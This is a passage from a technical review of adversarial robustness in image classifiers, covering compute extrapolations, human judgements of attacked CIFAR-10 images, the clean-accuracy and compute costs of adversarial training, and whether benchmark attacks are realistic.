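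Whether robustness is predicted to have a limit depends partly on the choice of formula. The envelope method, which assumes no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 for PFGM++ images at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. The runs don't show which is right, because all of them used much less compute.

Even if the floor is real, the fit doesn't explain what causes it. Some attacked images may no longer show the labelled object, and some labels in the dataset may be wrong. Part of the floor could also come from a weakness shared by all the runs, since every one trained a WideResNet with the TRADES loss. A different method might remove that part.

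### The estimate of 10³⁰ operations

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, and about 700 million times the compute used for the record WRN-94-16. The largest run in their fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate is an extrapolation by a factor of about four billion.

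With the published constants, the best use of 10³⁰ operations is a network with about 3 trillion parameters trained on about 45 trillion images. The formula predicts 88.7% accuracy for that network. Predicted accuracy never reaches the human figure of 90.46%, which is slightly above the formula's limit, so 10³⁰ operations is better understood as the point where it has almost stopped rising.

The curve is so flat there that a small change in the target accuracy greatly changes the compute estimate. The same formula gives about 10²⁸ operations for 88% accuracy and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 87%, so lowering the target by one point cuts the compute by a factor of about 45. Rounding E to two decimal places can shift the predicted accuracy by 0.4 points. The estimate supports Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up the current recipe is impractical, but the exponent of 30 could easily be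 wrong by several units.

### People's answers on the attacked images

Under AutoAttack, the WRN-94-16 fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it misclassifies even without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 and then the originals. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

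On average, the three people labelled 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 managed 1,160, or 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}=90.46\%$$

They then sorted the 2,629 images into valid and invalid ones. An image was valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and they call these images "deceptive". The others were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

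Dropping the invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classifies 7,371 correctly, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Average human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Invalid images account for about seven of the 26 points between the network's original score and 100%. The other 1,902 failures, 72% of the total, are on images whose class people can still recognise.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. The network is trained to label that image a horse, which could make it worse at recognising dogs. The researchers suggest removing such images from training too, but did not test whether this helps.

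### How reliable is the human figure?

The three judges worked with the researchers who ran the study and knew the images had been attacked. The web page they used displayed the prompt "Guess the perturbed image!" and their running scores. A judge who sees something doglike may suspect a trick and choose another class, so people who don't know about the attack might do worse. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are few, and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

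The judges also made mistakes on the original images. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, which implies that they misclassified between 11% and 15% of the originals, or about 300 to 400 images, depending on whether 25% means percentage points or a quarter of the original accuracy. They misclassified an average of 954 attacked versions, so roughly a third of the human error in the 90.46% figure would have occurred without any attack. Some of the 727 invalid images may also have been unclear before the attack, because the definition of invalid considers only answers on the attacked version.

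The assumption about the other 7,371 images probably overstates human accuracy. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), sixty students classified the unaltered test set, with six students per image and no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, or about 609 errors in 10,000. If 300 to 400 of these errors fell among the 2,629 images, as the judges' results suggest, another 200 to 300 would fall among the 7,371. That would lower the human figure to about 87% or 88%, before counting any errors the attack causes on those images. This correction is rough because it combines results from two groups of people.

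The human figure also isn't comparable with the network's robust accuracy, because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the WRN-94-16, and people saw only the resulting images. An attack designed to fool a particular person would presumably fool that person more often. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same point, and say that their figure shows how often the correct class is still visible.

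For similar reasons, 79.49% may overstate the network's performance. Images were removed only from its failures, which can only raise its score. The judges also saw only one attacked version of each image. Even if that version misled them, another change within 8/255 might have fooled the network while leaving the object clear to people. Discounting the failure would require showing that every change within this limit that fools the network also hides the object from people.

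The 727 images are also specific to this network. An attack on another network would produce different changes, so people would have to judge the images again for each new network. Dropping invalid images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues suggest, would therefore lose much of the convenience of a fixed, automatic test. They also recommend the more basic change of designing attacks that keep the object recognisable.

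### Does human accuracy limit what a network can do?

A network may be able to classify some invalid images correctly more often than chance, because the benchmark's label describes the original photograph and the network may use traces of it that people overlook. Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that neither people nor networks can do this is too strong. Networks already beat people on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. In Ho-Phuoc's comparison, the best network reached 96.96% accuracy, about three points more than the students.

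Perfect robustness is impossible if an attack can turn two test images with different labels into the same picture, because any answer would be wrong for one of them. The human study shows that some attacked horses look like dogs to people, but not that they are within 8/255 of an actual dog photograph. The close match between the predicted limit of 89.8% and the human figure of 90.46% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Another formula could lower the predicted limit by several points, more realistic assumptions could do the same to the human figure, and neither has to equal the best possible score for a network.

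### Small changes that do mislead people

Other experiments support the idea that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals by attacking four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for a fifth of a second, and asked which of nine classes it belonged to.

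They limited the Euclidean length of each change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values). At a length of 30, changes made by attacking one of the robust networks led people to name a different class about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a chosen class, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Changes made by attacking the ordinary network had very little effect on people. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

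Invalid images become a problem only once networks are fairly robust, because fooling a robust network often requires changing features that people use too. Changes that look like faint noise to people are enough to fool an ordinary network.

However, these changes were larger than the benchmarks allow. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change with a length of 30 typically alters each value by 7.7% of the colour range, compared with limits of 3.1% for CIFAR and 1.6% for ImageNet. Changing every value of such an image by 8/255 would give a length of about 12. The robust networks were also trained against attacks limited by Euclidean length. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against l-infinity attacks, like those in the RobustBench rankings, were much less effective for steering people towards a chosen class.

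Changes to an image typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a robust network to cause the same error rate. To keep the comparison fair, this was a second network with the same training as the one under attack. A range of changes therefore fools a robust network but not most people, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that people could still classify most of the images that fooled their network.

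There is little evidence for other datasets at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of this size to CIFAR-100 images "not infrequently" altered what people saw, for instance turning a house into a road. But this is an informal observation without a count, from a paper defending one method against published attacks.

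### Images that people and robust networks classify differently

If robust networks failed mainly where people do, the two should also agree on other unusual images. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks from Liu and colleagues' study, a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. They took the networks in pairs and searched for images that one network would confidently assign to class A and the other to class B. The search minimised

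$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. It did not alter individual pixels. Instead, it adjusted the input to BigGAN, so the results contained object-like shapes. It also used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

This produced 1,008 images from eight classes, such as golden retriever and garbage truck. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image. A participant's choice matched the majority choice of the others about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's choices on the images designed around it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

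The average is 50% by design, because the two networks in a pair always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The experiment shows that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues ran simulations in which people's choices followed one of the networks, and that network scored 85% to 88%.

Networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure of how much people and robust networks disagree in general. Seventeen other robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

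These results weaken the broad claim that robust networks fail where people do. People agreed with each other on many images that the networks classified differently. The results are still consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' count of invalid images, because the two studies cover different kinds of image. Adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same within ε of a photograph, and Reznik and colleagues' images weren't restricted to that range. Their study also used networks trained on ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. An attack could therefore make a CIFAR-10 horse look like a dog to both people and networks, even if people and networks disagree about many images further from any photograph.

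Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary WRN-28-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about ten for real photographs of a class. The network therefore confidently classifies a vast range of images that people would not recognise. The comparison probably overstates the gap between the network and people, because real photographs of a cat are only some of the images people would recognise as a cat.

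Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. Only the few classes with the narrowest ranges produced images that began to look right to people. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of their 17 networks agreed better with people, but they used a different measure, and 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. All 17 had also been adversarially trained, with robust accuracies between 39% and 61%, so adversarial training could bring a network somewhat closer to human perception even if each further gain in robustness does not.

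## What does this robustness cost, and what does it leave unprotected?

An ordinary WRN-28-10 misclassifies about 400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The most robust version that Wang and colleagues trained misclassifies 756, nearly twice as many, and training it took about nine times as much compute per image. But it still classifies 67.31% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, while an ordinary network misclassifies practically all of them. This protection applies to changes of at most 8/255 per colour value and extends only partly to other kinds of change.

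### Lost accuracy on clean images

Researchers who publish a robust network usually report its clean accuracy without saying what ordinary training would have achieved. Bunzel looked up that missing figure for the 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings. One of these is a second CIFAR-10 ranking, which limits the Euclidean length of the change (the l2 norm) to 0.5. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy:

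| Ranking | Robust networks | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

The matched comparison better measures how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. But Bunzel found a published figure for the same network in only 90 cases. For another 94, he used a related network, such as a WRN-40-8 in place of a WRN-70-16.

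These approximate matches hardly affect the CIFAR-10 average, but they seem to inflate the one for CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points behind its match. The match must therefore have 95.34%, which is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and measured against that, the gap is 5.6 points. The average for exact matches is safer, though it rests on ten networks. (Some of the paper's figure captions are also wrong. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, while the tables list several above 93%.)

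Some independent evidence supports the ImageNet average. Singh and colleagues trained seven networks with convolutional stems normally, then adversarially. The networks' average clean accuracy fell from 81.0% after normal training to about 73.4% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.6 points.

### Did generated data narrow the gap?

Bunzel's averages include many old networks, so they overstate the cost of the current CIFAR-10 recipe. For the WRN-28-10, whose clean accuracy with ordinary training is about 96.0%, most of the gap has closed:

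| Added images | Clean accuracy | Gap to ordinary training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32% | 11.7 points | 54.44% |
| 100 million DDPM | 87.50% | 8.5 points | 63.38% |
| 1 million EDM | 91.12% | 4.9 points | 63.35% |
| 20 million EDM | 92.44% | 3.6 points | 67.31% |

On CIFAR-100, the same network was 18.3 points behind with a million DDPM images and 8.2 points behind with 50 million EDM images. The yearly averages also fit this explanation. Robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged between 84% and 89% clean accuracy each year from 2018 to 2022, and 93.16% in 2023, the year of Wang and colleagues' EDM results.

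The robust network has an advantage in this comparison because the ordinary one trained on only 50,000 images. The advantage is probably small, since half a million external images raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points in Carmon and colleagues' experiments. Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does, can recover more of the lost accuracy.

Whether a gap of 3.6 points is worth accepting depends on how often someone attacks the system. Suppose that all mistakes are equally costly and that a share p of the images has been altered by the strongest attack within 8/255. The ordinary network is right on 96.0% of the other images and none of the attacked ones. The two networks then make equally many mistakes when

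$$0.960\,(1-p)=0.9244\,(1-p)+0.6731\,p$$

which gives p ≈ 5%. Below that rate, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Without generated images, the robust network would pay off only above about 18%. In an application where a single successful attack does great harm, the threshold would be much lower.

### Training and running costs

Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2, the vision transformer that reached 74.97% robust accuracy, for 10,000 epochs, which took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256 cluster. The smaller ViT-B/2 trained about three times as fast, so its 6,000-epoch run took about 8 hours, and it reached 72.52%. The ViT-L/2 run therefore took more than five times as long for a gain of 2.45 percentage points.

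Ordinary training of the same ViT-L/2 on the same number of images would take about five hours, a ninth of the time. But ordinary training on CIFAR-10 rarely lasts 10,000 epochs. The robust run processes 50 times as many images as an ordinary run of 200 epochs and uses nine times the compute per image, so it uses 450 times as much compute in total.

To estimate the electricity and emissions from GPU time, Debenedetti and colleagues multiply the power drawn by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, and assume a price of $0.12 and emissions of 566 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Wang and colleagues' 2,000-epoch WRN-70-16 run takes about 2,650 GPU-hours. With these factors, and if each GPU draws 400 watts, the run uses roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours, costs about $200 in electricity and emits just under a tonne of CO2. Research uses far more GPU time than a single run. For example, Singh and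 colleagues' ImageNet study took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

Some ways of training on ImageNet use less compute, and adding more again brings only small gains. Singh and colleagues measured compute in combined forward and backward passes per training image. Their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% robust accuracy after 100 passes and 50.2% after 1,200, so twelve times as many passes added 3.8 points. The pass counts exclude the ordinary training that came first.

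Once trained, a robust network needs no more computation per image than an ordinary network of the same design. According to Wang and colleagues, purification, a defence that cleans each incoming image with a generative model, takes at least tens of times as much computation when that model is a diffusion model.

The most robust networks are large. An ordinary WRN-28-10 needs 10.5 billion operations per image, while the WRN-94-16 needs about ten times as many and ViT-L/2 about fifteen times as many. ViT-L/2's clean accuracy, 95.76%, is close to the ordinary WRN-28-10's, so a user who switched from the WRN-28-10 to ViT-L/2 would lose almost no clean accuracy but would need about fifteen times the computation for every image, attacked or not.

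### Larger, sparser and more concentrated changes

Robust accuracy declines steadily as the l-infinity limit grows, with no sudden drop just beyond the limit used in training. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained at 4/255, has a robust accuracy of 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. An attacker who can double the training limit therefore almost halves the model's robust accuracy.

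Singh and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks under two limits that they never used in training. The l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image at 2, and the l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes at 75, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

| Network (l-infinity training) | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 65.88% | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
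| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40% | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| Swin-B (Liu and colleagues) | 76.16% | 56.16% | 47.86% | 23.91% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

All of these networks keep some protection against l2 and l1 attacks, but the l-infinity score is a poor predictor of how much. The ViT-B is 1.5 points behind the ConvNeXt-B under l-infinity attack, but seven points ahead under l2 and almost nine under l1. Adding the convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T raises robustness by less than a point under l-infinity and by about ten points under both l2 and l1. Singh and colleagues consider the reason an open question.

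Improving l-infinity robustness can reduce l2 and l1 robustness. When Singh and colleagues added strong augmentation to the standard ConvNeXt-T, l-infinity robustness rose by 4.9 points, while l2 robustness fell by 4.3 and l1 robustness by 4.0. Training against several norms at once is possible, but they note that it gives less robustness in each norm than training for that norm alone.

### Why protection carries over only partly

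The three limits allow changes of different shapes. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values, they compare as follows:

| Limit | Change per value if spread evenly | Values it could change by half the colour range |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 4/255 | 0 |
| l2, 2 | 1.3/255 | 16 |
| l1, 75 | 0.13/255 | 150 |

The l-infinity limit defines a box around the image and the l2 limit defines a ball, and neither contains the other. The corners of the box are 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, from the image, well outside a ball of radius 2. But the ball extends far beyond the faces of the box in directions that change only a few values. Training inside the box therefore covers l2 changes spread thinly over the picture, but not those concentrated on a few pixels.

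A linear classifier shows how this affects robustness. If its score is a weighted sum of the colour values with weights w, the most that each attack can lower the score is

$$\epsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \epsilon_2\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$$

for l-infinity, l2 and l1 in that order, ignoring the limits of the colour range. Take two classifiers whose absolute weights both add up to 1. One spreads them evenly over all the values, and the other puts them equally on just 100 values. The l-infinity attack lowers both scores by the same amount, 0.016. The l2 attack lowers the score by 0.005 for the evenly spread weights and 0.2 for the concentrated ones, and the l1 attack by 0.0005 and 0.75.

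L-infinity training thus rewards a small total weight, whether or not that weight is spread out. Two networks with the same l-infinity robustness can therefore differ greatly under the other attacks, as the ConvNeXts and vision transformers do. Real networks aren't linear, so this argument explains the pattern but doesn't predict the numbers.

### Noise, blur and bad weather

Most image damage is accidental. RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression:

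| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | ordinary | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| WRN-70-16 | l-infinity, no external images | 85.29% | 76.37% |
| WRN-70-16 | l-infinity, external images | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| WRN-70-16 | l2, external images | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| WRN-28-4 | augmentation and injected noise | 96.73% | 92.78% |

L-infinity training helps against corruptions, although the benefit may look larger than it is because the ordinary network in the table is smaller. Without external images, the robust network is only three points more accurate than the ordinary one on corrupted images, because its clean accuracy is much lower. Networks trained on EDM images are not in this ranking, but they would probably do better because their clean accuracy is higher.

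L-infinity training is still a poor choice for someone concerned mainly with corruptions. The l2 version of the same network is more than five points better on corrupted images and also more accurate on clean ones. The small WRN-28-4, which was trained directly for robustness to corruptions, is ten points better than the l-infinity network.

### Are the benchmark's attacks realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple detector could catch nearly all the altered images. They also worry that such a severe benchmark discourages methods useful in practice.

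Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. It measures the strength of each pattern and passes the results to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. They attacked an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the random forest caught every attacked image in the test. The forest missed 53% of the images from DeepFool and 43% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, two methods that look for the smallest change that causes an error.

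The detector also reduces accuracy. Its published scores imply that it flagged 23 of 300 clean images, or about 8%. If the system rejected every flagged image, the loss would exceed the 3.6 points of clean accuracy that a WRN-28-10 loses through adversarial training with generated images.

The experiment also didn't test robust networks. Tiny changes fool an ordinary network, so DeepFool can stop early and leave few traces, while AutoAttack uses much more of its allowance than it needs. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes, which might be easier to detect whichever attack produced them. A change can also be detectable without being visible or altering the object. People correctly labelled 64% of the attacked images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' record network.

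Lorenz and colleagues' other objection is that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the random forest missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4.3% at 64 by 64. DeepFool's images remained about as hard to detect. This shows that an attack's detectability depends on resolution, but it doesn't show whether a training method that works on CIFAR also works on larger images. The ImageNet recipes are better evidence on that question. Adversarial training carries over, but details such as the best augmentation and weight decay do not.

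A benchmark can also be useful without imitating a realistic attacker, because its purpose is to test whether any change within the limit alters the network's answer. An attacker who must also avoid a detector has fewer changes to choose from, so a network that withstands every change within 8/255 also withstands the subset that evades the detector. A worst-case score may therefore understate the network's accuracy against such an attacker, but it cannot overstate it if the attacks used to measure it are strong enough.

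Detectors, moreover, can be attacked themselves. Lorenz and colleagues' attacks made no attempt to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a change that maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,s(x+\delta)$$

where s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding it. A random forest has no useful gradients, but the attacker could train a smooth imitation of it and attack that, much as a smooth approximation exposed MeanSparse. A detector's success against attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence of security.

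The objection about realism is stronger when attackers ignore the limit. Someone trying to fool a deployed classifier can rotate the picture, cover part of it with a printed patch or try many photographs. A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 gives no guarantee against any of these.
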